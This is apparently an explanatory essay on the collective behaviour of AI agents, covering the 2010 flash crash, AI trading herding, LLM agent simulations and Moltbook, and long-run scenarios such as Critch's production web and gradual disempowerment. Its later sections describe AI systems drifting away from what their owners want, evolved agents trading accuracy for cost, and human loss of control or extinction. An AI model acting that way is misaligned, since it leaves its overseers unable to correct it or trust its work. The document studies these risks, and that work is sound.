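Readers may not notice when repeated AI rewriting makes a text less accurate. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts more polished and credible after 100 retellings by AI, although the texts conveyed the facts less well. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing made medical texts sound more certain. With one Claude 4.5 model, 20% of texts expressed more certainty than the original after one paraphrase, and 40% did after five.

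The chain becomes a loop when agents receive their own published output. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had models write short articles from a mixture of true and false reports. One group of writers also received the previous round's articles, while the other received more outside reports instead. By the fifth round, feeding the articles back had raised the share containing a complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, while the share endorsing the claim had fallen by 8.3 points. An article that reports a false claim without endorsing it still passes the details to the next writer. But later writers repeated the errors about as often when Liu removed those details from the returned articles, probably because the outside reports still contained them.

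### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, feedback can happen within seconds. A trade changes the price and the trading volume, other programs react, and their trades change both again. The programs involved in the 2010 crash followed much simpler rules than today's language-model agents, but trading records let researchers trace their interaction closely.

The flash crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The table gives the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, and in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

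| New York time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | With markets already nervous, a mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, and other buyers absorb the first sales. |
| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders sell too, and the E-mini falls about 3%. Other traders buy the cheaper futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
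| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly back and forth. They trade over 27,000 but end up with only about 200 more than before. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's safety system pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini stabilises and soon starts to recover. |
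| 2:40–3:00 | In over 300 shares and funds, more than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price. |

CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion. A fund's selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Panic raises volume, so the program sold faster as the market got worse. High-frequency traders passed 27,000 contracts among themselves while hardly adding to their holdings, but these trades still counted as volume. Under the 9% rule, they alone would have led the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

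The fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. In that earlier sale, the program also took account of price and time, people did some of the trading, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell. On 6 May, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes.

### Rival explanations

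Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders reacted to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before. The short-term traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. The official report drew on an early version of this study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC, so the report and the study do not independently confirm each other.

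The data company Nanex disputed the fund's role, arguing that its program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were for immediate sale. They suggest that the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line broke down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal patterns in the orders hours before the crash. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) stresses that several high-frequency firms stopped trading because they distrusted their data, which removed buyers while others kept selling. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

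These accounts disagree mainly about what started the fall. A large sale or a manipulator could have started it, and the volume rule and the departing buyers could then have made it worse. The firms that withdrew over the same data problem also showed correlated behaviour. Withdrawing was a sensible precaution for each of them, but it left the market with fewer buyers.

The five-second pause stopped the fall in the E-mini by giving buyers time to place orders while no one could trade. Individual companies' shares had no comparable pause. In June 2010 the SEC approved one, which stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 price bands replaced it, preventing trades too far from the recent average price.

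### Herding by AI trading agents

Traders herd when many of them buy or sell the same thing at once, either because they copy one another or because they react alike to the same news. Agents built on similar models could react alike without any contact with one another. Financial authorities examined AI's effects on the stability of the financial system in 2025, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* and at workshops reported by OSFI, Canada's banking regulator. Most workshop participants thought AI could, without suitable safeguards, increase the risks to financial stability.

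In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden responded to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a wait-and-see approach. She said the Bank was running simulations to test whether herding by AI agents could amplify selloffs (Insurance Journal, 2026). In a June speech, she warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents might also threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

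Some indirect evidence supports these warnings. Different models share many errors, and automated reactions compounded quickly in the 2010 crash. Traders also herd without AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that selling by hedge funds with similar government bond strategies contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs.

Some evidence points the other way. The French episode had only limited effects on other markets. Trading firms also give their agents different data, instructions and risk limits. Differences in the information agents receive can matter a lot, as they did for the GPT-4o travellers on Braess's network. Models that make the same mistakes on test questions also won't necessarily make the same trades.

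Watching how agents trade on ordinary days may not reveal how alike they are, because a crisis could give them all the same reason to sell. Chen's 67 models, similarly, all failed together more than twice as often as their pairwise correlations predicted. The Bank is therefore also considering "kill switches" for trading, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports. Switching off agents that are selling would interrupt a feedback loop, but switching off buyers would remove demand just when the market needed it, as happened when firms withdrew in 2010.

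## What simulations of agent populations can show

The Bank of England has run simulations of trading agents to learn how they behave without waiting for a costly real crisis. In a simulation, researchers can run the same population a hundred times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a live market. But the results depend on the agents and rules the researchers chose, so they apply to real agents only as far as those choices match reality.

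### Mild preferences and a divided grid

In the classic example, the economist Thomas Schelling asked what happens when members of two groups choose where to live based on who their neighbours are (*Dynamic Models of Segregation*, 1971).

In a small version, seven X's and seven O's live on a grid of 16 cells. A resident's neighbours are those in adjacent cells, including diagonals. Residents are content if at least half of their neighbours belong to their own group. They take turns row by row, from left to right, and any who are not content move to the empty cell where their own group makes up the largest share of neighbours.

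| Row | Start | After 4 moves | After 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X O X O | X X · O | X X · O |
| 2 | X O · X | X O O · | X · O O |
| 3 | O X O O | O X O O | X X O O |
| 4 | · X O X | X X O X | X X O O |

The X in the top left corner moves first. Only one of its three neighbours is an X, so it moves to the bottom left corner, where two of its three neighbours are X's. Each move also changes the neighbourhoods of the agents that stay. The O in the second cell of row 2 is content on its first turn, with three O's among its six neighbours. By its second turn, more X's have moved in around it and only two of its seven neighbours are O's, so it moves too, after which every agent is content.

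On average, 29% of a resident's neighbours belonged to its own group at the start and 84% at the end, although every resident would have been satisfied with 50%. This starting arrangement was unusually mixed, and other starting arrangements lead to other patterns. But on large grids with random starts, strong separation typically appears once residents want about a third of their neighbours to be from their own group.

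The final grid would also satisfy residents who demanded 55%, since each of them has at least 57%. Schelling therefore warned that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the overall pattern. It is also risky to infer that mild preferences divided a particular city, because the model shows only that they are enough to do so. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, praises the model's beauty but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Schelling listed the practices of organisations as a separate cause of segregation.

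### Building a simulation from language models

In Schelling's model, all residents follow one fixed rule. A language-model simulation replaces that rule with a prompt describing a character or a task, and the language model's output determines what the agent does.

Because a language model keeps no record of earlier events outside its prompt, each agent needs a separate memory. In *Generative Agents* (2023), researchers from Stanford and Google put 25 characters in a small virtual town, each with a written log of events. Before a character acted, the software retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries, and from time to time the model condensed the log into broader conclusions. The researchers gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Other characters passed on the invitation and some turned up, although the researchers had not scripted how the news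 would spread.

The simulation also needs an environment that determines what happens when an agent acts. In Schelling's model, the environment is just the grid. Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in 2023, uses another language model, called the "game master". If an agent writes that it buys bread, the game master determines whether the shop is open and whether the agent has enough money. This allows almost any action, but the result then depends partly on what the game master treats as plausible.

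A schedule sets the order in which agents act, which can change the outcome. For example, traffic may differ depending on whether drivers respond to the same report all at once or one at a time. Researchers also need measurements, such as the share of neighbours on Schelling's grid who belong to the same group. AgentSociety (2025) combined these parts in a much larger simulation, with 10,000 agents, and produced patterns such as political polarisation.

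### Four criteria for a society

Lee and colleagues nevertheless argue that no existing system is a society of agents in the full sense. They require a society to have shared rules about what agents may do and what happens to those that break them, in addition to the individual objectives described earlier. Agents that merely meet on the open internet therefore do not qualify.

The agents must also decide for themselves how to act. Lee and colleagues therefore regard trading programs that execute fixed strategies as a society of the firms that own them, not of the programs themselves. Finally, many agents must influence one another over time. Two or three haggling agents are too few, and a chatbot with a billion users doesn't qualify either, because its copies never affect one another.

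| System | Clearest strength | Main shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* | Autonomy | Cooperative goals, only 25 agents |
| AgentSociety | Scale | Cooperative goals, rules fixed by the designers |
| Naming-game populations | Autonomy | Nearly identical agents, very few options |
| Pricing experiments | Individual objectives | Few agents, narrow range of actions |
| Moltbook | Scale | Goals and autonomy unclear from public posts |

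Unintended collective outcomes can arise without a society in this sense. Two agents can flood a booking server, and the programs in the flash crash followed fixed strategies. The criteria are more useful for judging which real systems a simulation can represent. For instance, AgentSociety's cooperative agents are a poor basis for predicting how 10,000 agents with conflicting goals would behave.

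### Results that come from the experiment itself

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. The auditors looked for six features: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the prompt, agents unaware of the experiment's purpose, and a comparison with data on people. Only 14 simulations had all six, and 91% clearly lacked at least one.

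It is hard to keep models unaware of an experiment's purpose because their training data describes the famous experiments. When the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from each simulation, the models identified its purpose in 65% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for strategic games and social dilemmas. An agent that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may play the way textbooks describe, which reveals little about what it would do at a real booking server. However, a model that can name an experiment when asked may not act on that knowledge.

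One of five experiments that the auditors reran suggests that models sometimes produce the expected result because they recognise what is being tested. The experiment tested a theory of friendship in which three people form a stable group if, for example, two are friends and both are enemies of the third. The original prompt listed who was whose friend or enemy, and 61% of the outcomes fitted the theory. Agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the auditors gave agents distinct profiles and made them work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34%. Changing only the form of interaction had made almost no difference, so the drop came mainly from varying the profiles and hiding the purpose.

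A prompt can also produce the result directly by telling agents how to behave. In a simulation of fake news, the prompt instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. On average, 56% of agents believed the false story with that instruction and 33% without it. The six models classified about half of all the prompts as steering agents towards the result. This figure is rough, because the models' classifications agreed only moderately with those of human judges, and the models tended to flag ordinary descriptions of personality.

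The auditors conclude that collective effects "often vanish or reverse" under better conditions, which somewhat overstates their findings. A third of the agents still believed the fake story, and one of the five results persisted after the redesign, with a few agents still gathering far more friends than the rest.

The audit covers simulations that stand in for people and exempts studies of AI agents as such. Some of its criticisms apply less to those studies. Identical agents are an unrealistic model of a town's residents, but they may be a fair model of a market in which every firm buys the same software. Prompts that supply the result are just as much of a problem in both kinds of study, and so is sensitivity to wording, as when a new format for past rounds led GPT-4o travellers to take the bridge.

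Simulated agents also have nothing at stake. If a firm's pricing agent keeps losing money, the firm will change the agent's instructions or switch it off, but a simulated seller usually keeps the same prompt until the last round.

A simulation with many agents can also be a small sample. Agents in the same run influence one another, so a run with 10,000 agents still provides only one observation of how such a population behaves. If three out of three runs end the same way, the true rate of that outcome could still be as low as 37%, because an outcome with that probability happens three times in a row about 5% of the time. If 100 out of 100 runs end the same way, the rate is unlikely to be below 97%.

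### Twenty-five agents on a shared canvas

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes an experiment in which the expected pattern did not appear. Since 1986, Auber has run the Poietic Generator, a shared digital canvas, with human participants. Each person controls one square and sees the whole canvas, with no theme, goal or score. Common patterns often form anyway. In a kindergarten class, one child drew a small house, and the other children copied it within minutes.

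Auber then gave the canvas to 25 language-model agents, each controlling a 20-by-20-pixel square. In every cycle, each agent received a description of the whole canvas and a request to observe what was happening and do something together with the others. Auber expected noise at first, then shared forms. Instead, each agent produced its own elaborate picture and justified it with a sophisticated description. The canvas looked like a collage, with no common pattern.

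Auber's explanation is that people can take in only so much, which pushes them towards simple forms that others can recognise and copy. A model can describe any jumble in detail, so it does not need to simplify. Auber adds that unconstrained agents benefit the companies that sell computing by the token. The experiment does not test this, and models trained to give full, polished answers might draw the same pictures regardless of who profited.

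In the next phase, Auber set a word limit. An agent that could not describe the emerging shared forms within the limit had to copy a neighbour's pixels. Simple common patterns soon appeared, but some convergence was bound to follow because agents had to copy. The recorded session also had 9 agents instead of 25. A version with the word limit and no copying rule would show whether the limit matters on its own.

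Auber later replaced the limit with the goal of making the canvas hard to produce but easy to describe. Several agents then completed one another's shapes, forming a cat drinking milk. In the last phase, Auber also ranked the agents by how well they predicted the canvas and showed them the ranking. Some became leaders whom others imitated, until a new motif appeared elsewhere and other agents took the lead. According to Auber, some agents were already imitated more than others before the ranking existed, though the ranking may have amplified the difference.

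The failure in the first phase is more informative than the patterns that followed, because nothing in the prompt called for it. The agents could see everything and were asked to act together, yet no common pattern formed. Agents in the convention experiments had an easier task, since they only had to pick from a few labels. Auber calls the work preliminary, and the sessions lasted only about an hour, so it shows that a common pattern can fail to form but not how often that happens.

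### Who steers the agents on Moltbook

On an open platform such as Moltbook, no researcher writes the prompts, but observers cannot easily tell who does. People can influence the interaction in several ways, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans take part in it.

The most direct way for a person to steer an agent is to dictate its post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a security flaw in Moltbook's first days let people post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so Li tried to estimate human steering from how irregularly each agent posted. The measure was the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed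 the 15% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 55% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

These shares are rough, because an automatic agent can also post irregularly. An agent that runs every four hours and posts at random a third of the time scores about 0.82, which puts it in the unclear group. An agent that posts every four hours, but has one 44-hour gap among its 20 gaps between posts, scores 1.45. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours in early February 2026, so the outage alone could make a regular agent look human-influenced unless the calculation excludes it. Li also uses the restart after the outage to check the method, but writes in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that automatic ones did.

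The method can still raise doubts about some dramatic claims. *Agents in the Wild* describes governments and an organised religion as arising spontaneously within days. Li traced the first post about the religion, which worshipped crustaceans, to an agent with an irregular rhythm. None of the six widely reported phenomena that Li examined began with an agent whose rhythm was clearly regular. Comment counts are an even worse guide to what agents do on their own, since four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, almost all on a single day.

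Even when an agent posts without prompting, its owner has usually shaped what it posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that human-written files set an agent's beliefs, style and topics. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), Lai, Woemmel and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner broadened his agent's focus from affordable food to finance after noticing that it was "always responding to the same stuff". In the survey, 50 of the 53 owners had changed something about their agent. The survey covered only owners of unusually distinctive agents, so owners in general may intervene less.

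Moltbook also gives agents instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that agents fetched a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and worked through it. When Moltbook changed a hard constraint, such as the limit on how often agents could post, their behaviour shifted at once. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Someone who saw only the posts might have mistaken such a shift in behaviour for a new social norm.

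### Comparing simulations with the platform

Data from Moltbook can still show where simulations mislead. The characters in the virtual town formed relationships, but the researchers had given them memories and a social setting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors on Moltbook never returned to their own threads, and that only 3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

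The large population did not bring much variety either. Lai and colleagues measured how much 13.5 million posts and comments differed in meaning. One Reddit user's texts from a single week differed from one another 88% as much as posts by unrelated users did. For a Moltbook agent, the figure was 55%, and agents' output became even less varied over their first weeks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also reports that Moltbook's communities resemble one another more than Reddit's do.

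Such comparisons do not reveal the cause, which could be the models, the owners or the platform's checklist. Researchers could test the checklist's effect by simulating the same models with and without it. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents post more after receiving many upvotes. The votes may have caused this, or owners who saw a popular post may have asked for more. In a simulation without owners, researchers could assign upvotes at random and see whether posting still rises.

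### What a convincing study needs

The upvote experiment would need single-agent controls, in which a script gives a lone agent the same votes. If the lone agent increases its posting as much as agents in a group do, the effect does not depend on the group. Vaid used this check to trace the teams' early cheating to one sentence in their instructions.

The researchers would also need to know what happens by chance. Slezak and Hagh (2026), in *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures*, studied simple simulated builders that imitate tent caterpillars. They first let the builders act at random to see what structures arose without any special rule, and measured each result over 100 independent runs. The equivalent for the upvotes would be many runs in which no agent receives any.

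Repeating the simulation with several models and prompt wordings would show whether the result depends on a particular model or wording. The researchers should also test mixed populations, since agents on a real platform do not all run on the same model.

Preregistration, or publishing the predictions and measurements in advance, prevents researchers from picking whichever measurement shows a pattern. Researchers can still change the plan later. The PIMMUR auditors registered their plan in June 2026, then listed five changes, giving the reason for each and its likely effect.

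The researchers should test the simulation against field data not used to build it. They could predict how much posting rises after a popular post, then check the prediction on Moltbook among agents whose owners rarely intervene. A clear mismatch would mean the simulation had left out something important, but a match would not prove that upvotes work the same way in both places, since different motives can produce the same pattern.

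## Competition and selection over the long run

Most of the experiments described so far keep the same agents from start to finish. Over months and years, people replace agents that do badly and copy those that do well, and firms that automate may drive out the rest. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, but the population may still drift towards a result nobody wanted. Some researchers think this drift could end with people losing control of the economy, or even dying out.

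### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. One example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the way, but who is at the front hardly matters and may change during the walk. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be the easier way to keep one member out of that restaurant.

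Something has to correct departures from the path, and Critch calls this a control loop. On the walk, it is presumably the wish to eat together. In a market, competition can correct departures, because a firm that automates less than its rivals loses business until it catches up or closes.

A military example shows why adding people to a process may not change its result. Two countries each build a system that detects attacks, and each threatens all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. A catastrophic war follows whether the system retaliates automatically or people with orders to retaliate read the report and obey, because the people follow the same rule as the machine.

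### The production web

Critch's main example is a story about companies that gradually stop needing people:

1. Competing technology companies develop software that can manage a firm, and managers find that it does almost all of their work.
2. Firms that use it make more profitable decisions. The others fall behind, which puts pressure on every firm to automate.
3. Highly automated firms close deals faster, and they begin to trade mostly with one another. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
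4. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous payoffs.
5. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and even company directors no longer know whether their firms serve people or merely appease them.
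6. People realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms and cannot stop them. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes who does what in the story. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports on spending. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow faster, so stricter countries relax theirs. The ending stays the same, and no single firm, bank or government is to blame. The variations explain the concept well, but they are weak evidence for it, because Critch wrote them all and chose the ending.

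The idea of an economy that runs without people is older than this story. The blogger Scott Alexander had called it an "ascended economy". In 2020 Critch and Krueger described a self-sustaining machine economy, and treated unemployment caused by automation as a possible first step towards human extinction.

### Where the profits go

In the comments on the post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders fare so badly. An AI that does what its firm's shareholders want would still automate, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of its earnings. But the shareholders want to benefit from those investments eventually, so the AI would hand over the proceeds when they asked. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work to secure them. Christiano concluded that the story requires AI systems that fail to serve their own principals, which is the familiar problem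 of aligning one system with one person.

Perhaps firms that spend money on people would simply grow more slowly and lose out. Christiano thought this effect was too weak to matter. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, which leaves five times as much to spend on people. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, this owner's part of the economy shrinks by about 31% while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (Christiano's own estimate was about half, which is still a small loss over so much growth.)

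Critch replied with a more detailed account of one firm. At first, its automated chief executive regularly checks decisions with the board. This slows the firm down, so the board tells the chief executive to stop checking. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because rival firms are doing the same. Like the two agents at the booking server, the boards would all prefer that everyone keep the checks, but a firm that kept them alone would fall behind its rivals.

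Christiano answered that it is a standard case of misalignment when an AI keeps its board satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. The disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, so a system can be good enough for its owners to keep using and still become slightly less aligned each year.

Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much of a burden protecting human values would be under competition. Christiano thought the burden would be extremely small once individual systems did what their principals wanted. Critch agreed that supporting people would be a small burden in the long run, but expected firms that ignored human values to gain an early advantage that others would have to match. He thought these firms could easily cooperate on a simple goal like production, whereas agreeing on how to protect something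 as complicated as human values is hard. Christiano saw no reason for rivals to cooperate this way, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would just lose business to them.

Another commenter, Carl Shulman, added that a few governments could force a slowdown. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together accounted for over $54 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and he argued that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were in danger too. Critch still put the chance of this kind of race to extinction at 10% or more this century.

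Christiano's objection is strong against the original story, in which the firms' true goals are an opaque by-product of training. Critch's account of the boards is more convincing, and the theory of delegation games confirms that agents can serve their principals faithfully and still leave all of them worse off. But that theory does not show that the boards would keep accepting losses once their own survival was at stake.

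### How selection works

Critch's argument also depends on the spread of successful ways of working. This happens whenever agents vary, new agents resemble earlier ones, and some kinds get copied more than others, even if no agent wants to spread. Agents built on language models can meet all three conditions because their instructions differ, and users copy the instructions that work and drop the rest.

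The replicator equation describes the result:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of agents of type i, fᵢ is their average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A type spreads if it does better than average and declines if it does worse. For separate generations, a similar rule is:

new share = old share × fᵢ/f̄

Suppose that in each generation every agent earns 2 from its own work and meets one random partner. Some agents always help, giving up 1 so that the partner gains 3. If a share x of the population helps, a helper earns an average of 2 + 3x − 1 and any other agent earns 2 + 3x. With 90% helpers, a helper earns 3.7, any other agent earns 4.7, and the population average is 3.8. If agents reproduce in proportion to their earnings, the share of helpers in the next generation is 90% × 3.7/3.8, or about 88%.

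| Generation | Agents that help | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4% | 2.1 |

Agents with higher payoffs are copied more in every generation, yet the average payoff falls by almost half. The helpers create all of the extra value, but the other agents receive as much of it as the helpers do without giving anything up.

Reputation can prevent this decline. If agents help only partners known to have helped others, free riders do worse as long as qb > c, where b is the benefit of help, c is its cost and q is the chance of knowing a partner's record. In this example, q would have to exceed one third. But when there are no free riders, agents that help everyone do just as well as selective ones, so they can become common by chance, and free riders can then return.

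### Breeding cooperation

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models would discover such strategies on their own. Twelve agents running the same model began with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, donors chose how much to give, and recipients received double that amount. A donor could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After the 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

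The researchers measured cooperation by the agents' final wealth, which grew substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average donations started at 50–54% in those three runs and at 44% and 47% in the two that failed, so small early differences may have decided the outcome. Wealth rose in several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash before cooperation collapsed. Wealth declined in all five runs with GPT-4o.

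When agents could also pay to destroy some of a partner's wealth, the Claude groups became richer. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. All three models tested are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude tends to write more generous strategies than the ones it reads. In that case, donations would rise even if generous agents had no advantage.

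Later studies used newer models and other games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In simulated groups of 12, the more successful types of strategy multiplied until only one type was left. When all three types started in equal numbers, the aggressive type took over in 2–27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

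Cooperation did less well when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. Aggression won 52–77% of these runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance, so selection had mostly stopped favouring cooperation but did not strongly favour aggression.

Willis and colleagues found a bleaker result with larger groups. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy others whose agents earned more. The percentages below show where the final total payoff fell between the lowest possible (0%) and the highest possible (100%).

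| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared pool | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, 81–91% of users ended up with selfish agents. This is partly because an agent in a larger group gets back a smaller share of what it contributes. In the first game, which works like the public goods game described earlier, an agent gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of public-spirited agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators.

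Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two studies but doesn't resolve it. Differences in how agents could retaliate probably explain some of it. An agent with one partner can retaliate directly if that partner betrays it. The agents in Willis and colleagues' games saw only how many others had cooperated, so any retaliation also hurt the cooperators.

Selection can remove models as well as strategies. In *CoopEval* (2026), a mixed population shifted towards its better performers, and GPT-4o, Qwen-30B and one version of Gemini were eventually outcompeted.

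### A trait that nobody paid for

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) showed that selection can also change behaviour that has no price. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

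In one market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1 unit. An average agent initially used 309 tokens and lost 209 units a round, which would have bankrupted it in the fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens, and the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy had fallen to 10%, because agents make more mistakes when they write out less of their working.

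The agents knew nothing about payments or bankruptcy and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. To isolate the effect of the rewriting, the researchers also removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Selection for low cost therefore probably overcame a mild tendency for accuracy to rise, and some of the improvement in the first market may have come from the rewriting.

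Few real customers would keep paying for wrong sums, so the result is more relevant to work that buyers can't easily check, such as legal research or medical summaries, where a cheap and careless agent could stay in business for longer.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to society. It starts from the claim that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of the three can function without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, the three no longer depend on people, and people's ability to steer them weakens. This requires no plot by AI systems and no sudden jump in their abilities.

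Wages connect production to what people want. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms that insist on human decisions may lose to faster rivals. Workers who expect automation have less reason to learn skills, which makes automating their jobs more attractive. People might remain rich through shares or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

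Culture has also depended on people, because an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on much of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in "Sydney", a moody persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney, these entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave like it.

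States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated security forces would depend on its citizens even less.

People could try to use one of these systems to correct another, but this may move the problem from one system to the other. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People then have money to spend, but they depend on the state more than it depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of what they earn on lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

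### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios treat society as almost passive. They include feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out people's ability to organise, protest and change the rules. How people respond depends on what they believe is coming. Just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank if enough customers act on it, the expectation of powerful AI could set off conflicts long before the technology arrives. Jedlička therefore expects a path with branches and reversals, and does not assume that the conflicts would be mild.

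Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that economic power can shape politics and culture, citing the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence both. But governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the example also supports Jedlička. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resistance would come too late to work. Unlike tobacco companies, the firms in the production web eventually don't need human customers or workers.

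Christiano's question applies here too. If AI systems serve their owners faithfully, the owners should hear about the danger early and have capable help responding to it. That makes an unnoticed slide less likely, but rival owners or governments may still not agree on what to do.

### Which steps have evidence

By late 2026, the first step in these accounts was visible. Firms were letting software set fuel prices and some air fares, and many programming projects included written instructions for coding agents. Adoption alone doesn't show that competition forced it, since firms also automate to save money when no rival threatens them.

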